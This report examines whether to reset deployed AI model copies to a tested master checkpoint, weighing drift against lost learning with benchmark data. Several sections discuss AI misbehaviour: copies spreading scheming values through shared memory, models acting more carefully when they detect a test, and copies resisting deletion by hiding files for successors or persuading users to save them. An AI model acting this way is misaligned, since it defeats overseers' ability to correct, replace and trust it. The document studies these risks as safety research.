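# Resetting AI copies from a master checkpoint and the cost of discarding what they learned

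## Master checkpoints, copies, and where an AI's learning is kept

Suppose a developer trains an AI model, tests it, saves it, and starts a thousand copies at a thousand firms. One copy processes insurance claims, another maintains a bank's old payment software, and a third negotiates purchase contracts for a chain of hospitals. On the first day, all the copies have the same abilities and, as far as the developer's tests can show, the same goals. After six months, they differ. The bank's copy has learned which undocumented module breaks the nightly run. The hospitals' copy has learned what each supplier will concede, and it may also have picked up a habit of slightly distorting the truth when it negotiates. The developer now has to decide what to do with the thousand copies.

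One answer is to reset them by deleting each copy and replacing it with a fresh copy of the saved original. This restores the goals the developer tested, but it also discards six months of learning at a thousand firms. The new copy at the bank, for example, will have to find the bad module again. Whether resetting is a good policy therefore depends on how valuable the learning is and whether the developer can save it without also saving the bad habits.

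### Weights, checkpoints and copies

The AI systems in this report are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a very large network of connected units, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news explainer published by Transformer in early 2026, describes how the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them until the network produces useful behaviour. A checkpoint is a file containing a snapshot of the weights, which captures what the model knows at that moment. The master checkpoint, or master, is the one the developer has tested and makes copies from.

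A copy is a running instance that started from the master, including the facts, skills and habits it has learned since, which are its experience. Drift is a change in the copy's goals, values or dispositions away from the master's. Experience and drift can be hard to distinguish. The hospital copy has learned about its suppliers, which is clearly experience, and has become less honest, which is clearly drift. But if being less honest gets it better prices, it will score higher on a test of job performance, and the drift will look like skill.

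Two kinds of training can put experience into a model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer could use the bank copy as the teacher and the master as the student, which would pass on what the copy learned without transferring its weights. However, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* showed that a student can pick up a teacher's misalignment even from number sequences with no visible connection to it.

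### The three places where experience can sit

Experience can sit in a copy's weights, in its context, or in files outside the model.

A model needs a training run to store learning in its weights. Transformer points out that a deployed model's weights don't change when a user tells it that it did well. This is partly a safeguard, since users with bad intentions could otherwise retrain the model through conversation. Some companies do train on usage. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can specialize a copy with little computation, because it leaves the master's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights on top of them. Transformer compares this to a sticky note in a cookbook, and one such adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. A thousand firms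 could share one master and each have their own adapter. To reset such a copy, the developer removes the adapter. If the training changed the main weights, the developer has to replace them with the master's.

The context is the text available to the model at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of its searches. Developers measure the limit on its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could take in about 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. A model can learn a lot from its context, and will follow a firm's style guide if shown one. But this learning does not change the weights, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context.

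The third place is external memory, which is the notes, logs and files that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) writes and later reads. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, describes a simple version. The model can create, read, edit and delete files in one directory, and the customer's own application stores them. The model looks through the directory before starting a task. Anthropic's system automatically adds an instruction to record progress there and a warning that the context "might be reset at any moment". External memory can hold far more than the context can, but a file has no effect until the model opens it and its text enters the context.

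| Where the experience sits | How it gets there | After a reset that keeps the files | After a reset that wipes the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A training run on new data | Lost; the master's weights return | Lost; the master's weights return |
| Context | Text enters during a session | Lost | Lost |
| External memory | The agent writes it down | Survives; the new copy can read it | Lost |

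The word "reset" can be misleading for the last row, because a fresh copy that reads its predecessor's notes picks up some of what the predecessor learned, and possibly some of its drift. Two developers who both reset their copies every night may have quite different policies if only one of them also deletes the files.

An ordinary chat session without memory already ends in a reset. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes its basic interface as stateless: the application sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The model can use earlier messages only by rereading them, and the programmer may write some of the earlier replies and present them as the model's. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but such a thread expires five minutes after the last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of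 its last use. The next session then starts from the same weights as the first. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because the model has no way to transfer what is in its context into its weights.

Copies of this kind have little chance to drift, and they learn nothing that lasts. The developer's dilemma begins when a product keeps something between sessions, as products now do. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces a single memory shared by its chat product and Cowork, where users hand over whole tasks. The memory draws on months of conversations, and users can browse it by topic and edit or delete any of it.

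### Why copies drift

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three routes by which a model's goals could change after release.

The first is training data that nobody selected for alignment, meaning for its effect on whether the model's goals stay as its developer intended. Before release, a developer can choose the training material carefully and remove tasks that reward bad conduct, but a copy that trains on the job learns from whatever comes up in its work. Something similar happens to people. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. A hospital copy that trains on six months of its own successful negotiations would be under the same sort of pressure.

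Reflection is the second route. An agent with a long, open-ended task has to consider whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, and the same reasoning can extend to its larger aims. It may come to treat several values as special cases of one simpler, broader value, much as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. It may then act on the broader value even where the old ones would have held it back. The conclusion is lost when a chat without memory ends, but it persists if the copy writes it into its files or later trains on it.

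Finally, ideas can spread between copies that share a memory bank or a stream of weight updates. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers an AI that starts its deployment aligned, or scheming only occasionally, and becomes a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. A copy that values lasting influence has a reason to pass its values on, which gives those values an advantage in spreading. The spread observed so far has happened through humans, when some chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts that call up the same persona in other people's chats.

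Only the first of these routes requires new weights. The other two can work through text alone, so copies that keep files can still drift even if the developer never retrains them. Experiments have examined the effects of badly chosen training data, but the claims that copies can drift through reflection or direct spread from copy to copy still rest mainly on argument.

The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour far outside it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. It is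 less clear how far this applies to other models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen such datasets and found average shifts from 0.565 down to 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable. The two newest models shifted least. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

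### Copies that act as one

Drift also matters to an argument about catastrophic risk. Human organizations spend much of their effort getting people with different aims to work together, but copies of one model might hardly need to. If they all have the same goal, they don't need payments, threats or contracts to cooperate, and each can predict fairly well what the others will do. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a company as "the product of a single mind", with a central AI that keeps sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing what they have learned. He is only 25% sure that this is roughly right. Shulman (2010) had argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that software copies of human brains could coordinate on a vast scale if fresh copies of one saved state regularly replaced them before their values diverged.

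The worry is that a thousand copies with the same bad goals might include no one who would expose a plot, as one person in a group of a thousand might. Large groups of agents already work together on tasks that people set them. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and had them look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Those agents were cooperating on an assigned task, so this isn't evidence of collusion against anyone.

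The argument assumes that the copies still share their goals when it matters, which may no longer be true after six months of separate work. Identical weights may not ensure shared goals even on the first day, because two copies that each want computing power for themselves would compete for it, much as humans often come into conflict despite being built alike.

Copies that have drifted apart are probably less able to act together against their developer, but the developer knows less about each of them because it ran its safety tests on the master. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chan makes the general point that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in early 2026, as Transformer reported, that earlier safety tests may no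 longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.

Resetting would keep the copies close to what the developer tested. An AI system that ran many copies of itself for its own purposes would also face the problem of divergence, and it could also reset them and lose what they had learned. If resets discard little useful learning, a careful developer and a misaligned AI could both keep their copies uniform with little loss, but if resets discard a lot, both have a reason to let their copies change.

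### What the developer can do

If the developer doesn't let the thousand copies keep running as they are, it has three options. One is to reset them all and wipe their files, which restores the master checkpoint's goals but discards everything the copies learned.

It can reset them and keep part of the experience as text. The bank copy's notes on the payment software would then go to its successor, ideally after someone has checked them for more than technical errors. Any skills the old copy never managed to write down would still be lost.

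The developer can also fine-tune the master on records of the copies' work, or distill the copies into it, and then start a thousand new copies from the result. Every firm could then benefit from what the copies at other firms had learned, where confidentiality allows. But this changes the one set of weights that the developer had tested. If the training passed on the hospital copy's untruthful habits along with its knowledge of suppliers, all thousand new copies would start with those habits.

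## How resetting stops drift, and what it cannot undo

In 2010, long before modern chatbots existed, Shulman worked out the case for wiping and restarting copies. He had in mind brain emulations accurate enough to do the original person's job, which nobody has built. Like a person, an emulation would learn all the time, and it would do so in the same simulated brain that holds its values, so its owner would have to deal with drift from the start.

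### A saved state with known motives

Shulman's argument has four steps:

1. A saved emulation has particular motives and loyalties, and every copy starts with the same ones.
2. The owner can find out what they are, by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations and by watching their software directly as it runs.
3. The copies are identical at the start, so what the owner learns about a few of them is true of all of them.
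4. Experience may later change a copy's values, so the owner deletes each copy after a short period of work and starts a fresh one from the saved state.

Resetting copies to a master checkpoint would give the owner any number of workers with the same stable motives. Shulman thought these workers could staff an army, a bureaucracy or a police force without drifting from its ideology, and could cooperate without a legal system to enforce their agreements.

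An owner could test copies far more thoroughly than an employer can test people. The owner could offer staged bribes to a thousand copies, delete them all, and start the working copies from a saved state that contains no memory of the tests. Resetting is the weaker step because it limits how long each copy can drift without slowing the drift itself. Every replacement starts from the same point, but this works only if values change slowly compared with the working period. That seems likely for a stable adult over an hour, but it is less clear for a language model that trains on its own work, given how little fine-tuning it took to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

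Shulman also saw resetting as a way to raise productivity. People do their best work when they are rested and interested, which is a small part of the day. An owner could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it was most productive, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came in. Shulman guessed that this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The owner would discard each copy when it finished and keep only its work.

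Something similar has happened with language models. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost coherence on long programming tasks and started wrapping up early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context. Clearing the context and starting a fresh agent fixed this, as long as the old agent left a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Summarizing the earlier conversation wasn't enough. The resets kept the files, but they took extra time and tokens. The behavior had largely disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.5, and the engineer stopped using resets. The productivity argument, unlike the argument about motives, therefore depends on a weakness that a developer may be able to train away.

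Some jobs take much longer than an hour to learn. For these, Shulman suggested letting an emulation acquire the information it needs, saving it again, and making the short-lived copies from the new snapshot. This keeps some of what resetting would discard. The bank could let one copy work with its payment software for six months and then save it, so that every later copy starts out knowing about the bad module. But that copy may have drifted during those six months, and nobody has tested the new snapshot. If a thousand firms each did this for a different job, every one of their snapshots would need its own round of tests.

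Shulman also proposed training many copies by different methods and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. That could make drift worse, because the best performer may be dishonest, like the hospitals' negotiator.

In one of Shulman's examples, the purpose of resetting is to make the copies forget. Two countries that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors look around freely. Shulman suggested joint teams of emulations, with copies loyal to each side, whose messages to the outside are short and public. Regularly returning the inspectors to their saved states would prevent them from carrying military secrets home. The owner would have to wipe their notes as well. A firm might also want to reset an AI copy that had seen one client's confidential prices before assigning it to that client's competitor.

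### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that this approach could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to the tasks they do, and there may be no easy way to merge the adapted minds into one that has all their skills. The emulation that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in that task.

Shulman's snapshots address part of this, because an owner could keep a separate master for each trade. Hanson expected that all the workers in some range of tasks would be copies of one intensely trained emulation, which would make it a bit easier for them to coordinate. His later book, *The Age of Em*, describes a society in which most emulations are temporary copies that last for one short task. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said that these copies typically run for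 only a few hours before they end or retire. So Hanson came to expect short-lived copies too, but he doubted that they would form a single vast organism with one set of goals. Developers of language models can now try to merge specialists by distillation, so experiments can show how easy merging is.

Hanson also questioned whether anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it. He thought Shulman pictured values as something like a small file that every part of a large system could share. But if the parts of a mind adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences might be expensive. This is a good objection to repairing copies but a weaker one to replacing them, because a reset removes everything a copy has learned, so the owner doesn't have to work out which part was drift. If values did sit in a separate file, the owner could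 restore that file and leave the skills alone, and nobody would need to reset a whole copy.

Hanson's other main point was that shared values do less for cooperation than Shulman supposed. Property rights, contracts and trade already get people with different aims to work together, and even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He may well be right, but a developer that resets copies for safety wants them to behave as they did in its tests, whether or not they cooperate with each other.

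### Resetting a scientist every hour

An online thought experiment takes Shulman's scheme to an extreme. Someone uploads a "Gandhi-Einstein", a brilliant and ethical scientist, runs the upload at very high speed, and asks it to take charge of the world for everyone's good. The upload is reset to its original state after every hour it experiences. It can leave its successor only text, whether a book or a whole library. The hope is that the work will accumulate across resets, while the upload never holds power long enough to be corrupted.

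One problem is reading time. If the scientist reads 250 words a minute and each version adds 1,000 words to the book, the sixteenth version would need its whole hour to read what the first fifteen wrote. A searchable library would help, since each version could look up what it needed and rewrite old notes instead of adding new ones. But if the ideas behind a single step of the work take more than an hour to absorb, no version will take that step. Resetting the scientist once a week would leave more time for work, but their values would also have longer to change.

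The book could also carry a plan to stop the resets. A version that didn't want to end could leave instructions for its successors, or arrange something in the outside world for them to find. This may be very unlikely in any one hour, but the chance accumulates over many hours. If the probability were 1 in 10,000 each hour, independent of the other hours, the chance of at least one attempt during a year of hourly resets would be 1 − 0.9999^8,760, or about 58%.

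That figure is probably too high, even if the hourly probability is right, because identical minds in the same situation tend to make the same decision. A scientist who wouldn't resist in this hour probably wouldn't in the next. Only the contents of the library and the state of the world differ between the two hours, so the owner needs to watch those. The owner could avoid the library by editing the useful memories directly into the scientist's brain, but this would require the separation of knowledge from values that Hanson doubted.

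### Why changed weights need new tests

For today's language models, the most practical advantage of a master is that its test results stay relevant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then releases it. The results apply to the released model because users get the same weights that the evaluators tested. If the model then learns from its users, the results no longer describe the model they are using.

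The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights as it works. It talks to security researchers about software flaws and becomes better at exploiting those flaws than it was when evaluators measured that ability. It also finds that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less, even when the reason is false. It might also learn to recognize a test and be more careful during one. Constant testing may not solve the problem, because the assistant also learns from the tests. With updates as frequent as Cursor's, the developer would also have to finish a full round of safety tests every few hours to keep the results current.

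*SafeAnchor* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old and small open-weight model, on three subject areas in turn, using ordinary LoRA. The model's safety score fell by 47.8 points, more than half of its original value. The paper's own method, which tries to protect the parts of the model responsible for safe behaviour, kept 93% of the original score. Newer models may be more robust, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a copy has kept its safety training just because nobody tried to remove it. Removing the LoRA adapters would restore the original score, but the model would also lose what it had learned about the three subjects.

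Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. Their method relies on the rounding that developers do to save memory. In the models they studied, the released file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each code covers a small range of values. The method adds knowledge by moving weights only within those ranges, so rounding them again gives the original file, bit for bit. The update is a separate file that an operator can remove at any time.

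On published models, the method added 83–99% of a collection of real facts. It lets a developer reset a copy exactly and with few resources, but the updated copy still needs testing because, as Liu and colleagues note, the original model's validation does not carry over to it. In one series of updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by 13.7 points even though the released file could still be recovered exactly.

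Resetting a copy to the master's weights doesn't restore the whole system the developer tested if the copy keeps its files. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's memory keeps changing after release, while developers mostly test agents as if they had just started. They ran more than 400 simulated deployments of 50 to 200 sessions each, with ten memory systems and six models, and accuracy generally declined over the sessions. They measured whether agents could still answer questions correctly, not whether their goals had changed. Even so, developers can learn little about how the master will perform with six months of notes by testing it with an empty memory.

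*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that rules about individual models could lose their force if a model that was safe at release later drifts, either because malicious users feed it bad data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests, as one remedy, limiting how far a model may move from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it if it goes too far. Such a rule needs a good measure of distance, and nobody has a mature one. A scheduled reset that also wipes the files needs no such measure, because it returns the copy to the tested state however far it has moved.

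### Faults in the master

A reset can only make a copy as good as its master. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Starting a new chat wouldn't have helped, because every new chat ran on the same flawed weights. OpenAI had to go back to an earlier version, which it still had. A developer that relies on resets should therefore keep its old masters, even after releasing better ones.

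OpenAI could act quickly because the flattery was obvious. A master with a fault that appears only in rare situations, or one that behaves well whenever it detects a test, could pass every evaluation. Each reset would then restore the fault in every copy. Drift, by contrast, tends to make copies differ from one another, and one might behave oddly enough for someone to notice.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, has the same worry about whole societies. He imagines communities of simulated people in a virtual environment. A ruler who controlled the software could program it to return the people and their surroundings to an earlier state whenever something important was about to change, such as who held power or which religion was dominant. This ruler would be resetting people in response to dissent, whereas Shulman's owner resets copies on a schedule to keep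 them reliable. Outsiders could still destroy or hack the server, but it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

Karnofsky adds that a wiser society could use the same method to keep dictators out or to protect basic rights permanently. Shulman had likewise written that copies with fixed values could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. Both outcomes are far from a company resetting its office assistants, and Karnofsky's ruler needs complete control of everyone's environment. The danger to a society like ours is smaller but easier to imagine. Soldiers and officials sometimes come to see that their orders are wrong and refuse to carry them out. If AI copies held those jobs, the same change of mind would count as drift, and regular resets would prevent it.

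### What a reset leaves in place

If a copy's work caused it to drift, the same work may cause its replacement to drift too. The hospitals' new copy will start out honest, but it will have the same reasons to mislead the same suppliers. Its honesty might decline during each period of work and recover at each reset. If most of the decline happens in the first week, a monthly reset will do little good. The imaginary coding assistant's refusals would also wear away again, because its users would keep objecting to them. To keep the drift from recurring, the developer has to change what the copy learns from. Resets do make the problem easier to diagnose. If several fresh copies go wrong in the same way at the same job, the job is probably the cause.

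A reset also doesn't undo what the copy has already done. The contracts the hospitals' copy negotiated are still in force, and the suppliers remember how it treated them. The bank still runs the code its copy wrote. Emails, shared documents and notes to other copies survive unless someone finds and deletes them, and a firm can't delete most of its records just because an AI helped write them. This is why Karnofsky's ruler has to reset the environment along with the people.

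If a developer replaces its thousand copies one after another, those it hasn't reached yet can send the new ones messages that might carry drift. Replacing them all at once and wiping their files would prevent this, but every firm would then lose its experienced copy on the same day. Experiments are needed to find out how much drift can pass through text. If very little can, a developer could let its copies keep far more of their notes.

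### Copies that don't want to end

Shulman's scheme depends on the copies being willing to be deleted. He defines a superorganism as a group of emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and says that emulations who cared mainly about themselves would rather escape than be deleted.

Shulman gives several reasons why some emulations might accept deletion. One comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a later person, not strict identity. On that view, ending today's copy and restarting last night's might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman also cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He concedes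 that the comparison is imperfect, because the rebuilt person continues from the original, while a fresh copy is more like a sibling of the deleted one. Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Hanson thought it would be enough for copies to agree to the terms of their lives before those lives began.

But a copy's willingness to be reset can drift like any other disposition. Even if the master accepts resets when tested, a copy may stop accepting them after six months of work that it cares about. The copies that most need a reset may be the ones that no longer accept it. Operators therefore have reason to keep copies' working lives short and to make sure that no copy can interfere with its own replacement. An operator doesn't need a language model's permission to delete it, but a copy's objection could still matter if the copy can act on it, for instance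 by hiding a file for its successor or persuading a user to save something.

Deleting emulated people may also be wrong in itself. Some participants in the discussion of the hourly scientist thought it would amount to mass murder, while others compared it to losing some memories. Karnofsky describes a gentler arrangement, in which temporary copies finish their task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly so that they use little computing power. An AI developer can do something similar by storing old copies instead of deleting them. Each copy takes up little storage if it is only an adapter and some files, and the developer can return to it after finding a safe way to extract what it learned.

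## What experience is worth: agents with and without a reset

An old copy is worth storing only if it learned something useful. A developer can check this by running the agent through the same work twice, once with everything it has learned so far and once fresh, and comparing the scores. The difference, called the gain, is what the copy would lose if the developer reset it and wiped its files.

### Measuring the gain

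*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve agents with and without a reset in six domains: fixing software bugs, querying a database, forecasting furniture sales, mapping which radio channels are in use, estimating how long patients survive a fictional disease, and playing poker. Each domain is a series of 12 to 120 related problems that share a hidden pattern, such as a poker opponent who never folds. A model can't know the pattern from its training, but it can work it out from earlier problems. Most benchmarks are unsuitable for this comparison because their problems are barely related, so remembering earlier ones would give an agent hardly any advantage.

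For problem number t, the gain is

g_t = r_t(with history) − r_t(without history)

where r_t is the agent's score. A strong model may score well without learning anything, and a hard problem lowers both scores, so the subtraction is meant to leave only the effect of experience. To compare domains with different scoring rules, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the agent had left for improvement:

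normalized gain = (average with history − average without) / (maximum score − average without)

An agent that improves from 0.90 to 0.95 has made half of the possible gain, and so has one that improves from 0.20 to 0.60.

The run without history amounts to a full reset before every problem. Few developers would reset a working copy that often, and a monthly reset should reduce performance less, because the copy has the rest of the month to relearn what it lost. In the sales domain, the top-ranked agent got most of the benefit of experience after only about three forecasts.

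### A database that changes halfway through

In the database domain, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. Nobody tells it how the database is organized. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, electronics prices are in cents while the others are in dollars, and some tables exist for only two of the three categories. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used)/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

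One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and earns about 0.93. A fresh agent needs two or three queries. If it needs three, it earns 0.80, so experience is worth about 0.13 on this question.

After question 20, the database goes through a migration like those companies carry out. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays. The musical instruments data gets separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear. An agent that trusts what it learned earlier can still query the old price column and get a plausible answer that is now wrong. If a fresh agent would have earned 0.80 on that question, the gain is −0.80, which cancels the benefit from six questions like the one about verified purchases. The bank's copy would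 face the same danger if someone replaced the module it had learned to avoid.

Experience helped even with the migration. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 out of 40 with its history and 8.2 without it. The gain of 13.9 points was 43.6% of the possible 31.8.

### How much the agents learned

Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the history of its earlier problems in its context and no special memory system, had the highest average gain across the six domains, capturing 25.4% of the available gain. Gains differed greatly between domains, as shown in the table, which is calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report.

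| Domain | Average score without history | Average score with history | Maximum | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio channels | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Software bugs | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Patient survival | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. A developer would therefore lose a lot by resetting the sales forecaster and almost nothing by resetting the poker player.

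More elaborate memory systems mostly did worse. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons from earlier problems, captured 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and was the most expensive system, at $62.80 a run. Gemini 3 Flash with a plain history captured 16.4% for $7.60.

Some agents would have been better off with a reset. Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 poker hands when it kept its own notepad, compared with 317 when it played each hand fresh. Asawa and colleagues ran each agent without history only once, so any single comparison is uncertain, but five of the twelve agents did worse with history than without it in poker, and four did in software bugs.

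One cause is that agents overreact to their latest result. In the sales domain, an agent decided after one year's feedback that it had overestimated New York's demand for a bed frame, and it forecast flat sales for the next five years. The following year it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. A person with several years of sales figures would probably have changed the forecast much less. In the patient domain, an agent had seen useful evidence about certain patient groups in earlier studies, but it dismissed those groups as irrelevant and submitted the same survival estimate for 28 of the 36 groups.

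A low gain can therefore mean that there was little to learn on the job or that the agent failed to learn what was there. The second explanation probably applies to the survival domain, where experts confirmed that the pattern was learnable but no agent found it. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to reset agents, because if agents stored experience better, a reset would discard more useful experience.

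### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same twelve agents in late November 2026, with a top gain of 24.1%. These agents run on models that are now several releases behind. For newer models, the best evidence is Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which compares Claude models with and without memory on the database questions.

Every question in that study started a new session, so both runs reset the agent each time. Only the files in a memory directory could carry over, and the run without memory wiped those too. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the average scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.564 without its files and about 0.82 with them. Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.644 to 0.833, and Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838.

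If the maximum score is 1, as in the original benchmark, Opus 5 achieved roughly 60% of the available gain and the two newer models achieved 53%. The absolute gain fell from about 0.26 for Opus 5 to 0.18 for Opus 5.5, mainly because the newer model did better starting fresh. Wiping files may hurt performance less as masters improve, at least in jobs where a capable model can quickly work out the facts again. A better master would not help much with facts that nobody can work out, such as what a hospital's supplier conceded in March.

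Wiping its files more than doubled how far Opus 5.5 fell short of a perfect score, from 0.162 to 0.345. The agents had unusually good conditions for learning because they received the correct answer after each question, whereas the hospitals' copy never finds out the lowest price a supplier would have accepted.

The gain also depends on how the developer tells the model to use its memory. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026), a commentary on the Anthropic study, describes an older model whose score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when it was told more explicitly to read its notes, test its assumptions and save what it had verified. In another experiment, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept about ten and got much further.

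*SCLATE* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of memory than Asawa and colleagues do. It compared ten models over 346 rounds of work in two agent frameworks, and for every model, every memory setup scored higher than the same framework without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the one already built into the framework lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### Familiar jobs and new ones

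These comparisons cover only experience stored as text. AgentCL, another benchmark from 2026, is also designed for agents that learn through prompts and memory. Measuring what a developer loses by resetting weights requires a test that gives the same work to agents that learn through text and agents that learn through weight updates.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a test built from the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The learner works through 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules. A rule often returns after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The learner loses one point for each wrong answer or request for an example, and the full budget of 16 points if it fails the puzzle.

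Lenton and colleagues run each learner a second time and wipe its state before every puzzle. They then calculate the share of the possible saving that it achieved:

share learned = (spending with resets − actual spending) / (spending with resets − spending with perfect memory)

A learner with perfect memory would spend the usual amount the first time a rule appears and nothing on that rule afterward. Suppose a learner spends 50% of its budget with resets and 30% without them, and perfect memory would have spent 10%. The learner has saved 20 percentage points out of a possible 40, so it has learned half of what it could. A learner that spends more without resets than with them gets a negative score.

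After the 200 puzzles, two final tests measure how much less the learner spends than its reset version. One uses new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the other uses 100 rules the learner has never seen. The main comparison is between GLM-5.3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Learner | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM with notes of its own choosing | 12% | 0% |
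| GLM with a store of the examples it had paid for | 44% | −2% |
| GLM with expert guidance to save a tested program for each rule | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen with trained weights | 57% | 29% |

GLM's own notes had so little effect that the 12% could be due to chance, and storing the examples worked much better. The expert guidance made a large difference on familiar rules. On unseen rules, none of the text-based methods produced a saving clearly above zero, but training Qwen's weights did.

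This suggests that how much a reset hurts a copy's performance depends on where the experience is stored and what the copy will do next. Wiping a good set of notes will set the bank's copy back a lot if it is going to maintain the same payment software, but hardly at all if it is moving to an unrelated job. Removing a trained adapter may hurt performance in both cases, because training can improve skills that apply to new work.

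The comparison does favour weights in one respect, because Qwen learned from a stronger model, GLM, as well as from its own successes and failures. GLM showed Qwen what to do in the situations Qwen got into, and had access to expert guidance that Qwen couldn't see. But when Lenton and colleagues had GLM write notes for Qwen instead, the notes saved little unless Qwen also got the expert guidance, in which case they saved 34% on familiar rules. Lorica adds that part of the benefit of training came from learning to use the agent framework, which a firm could teach the master once, before copying it.

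### When forgetting helps

Old notes become harmful when the facts they record change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent added new notes without removing old ones. After the facts changed, it scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The agent with no memory had to look everything up again, so it found the current facts.

A note can also be wrong from the start. In one experiment Lorica describes, an incorrect note about a location repeatedly sent an agent the wrong way, until a separate review of its memory found the mistake. Without the note, the agent might have got lost once and then found the right way. Resetting the agent but keeping its files would have preserved the mistake.

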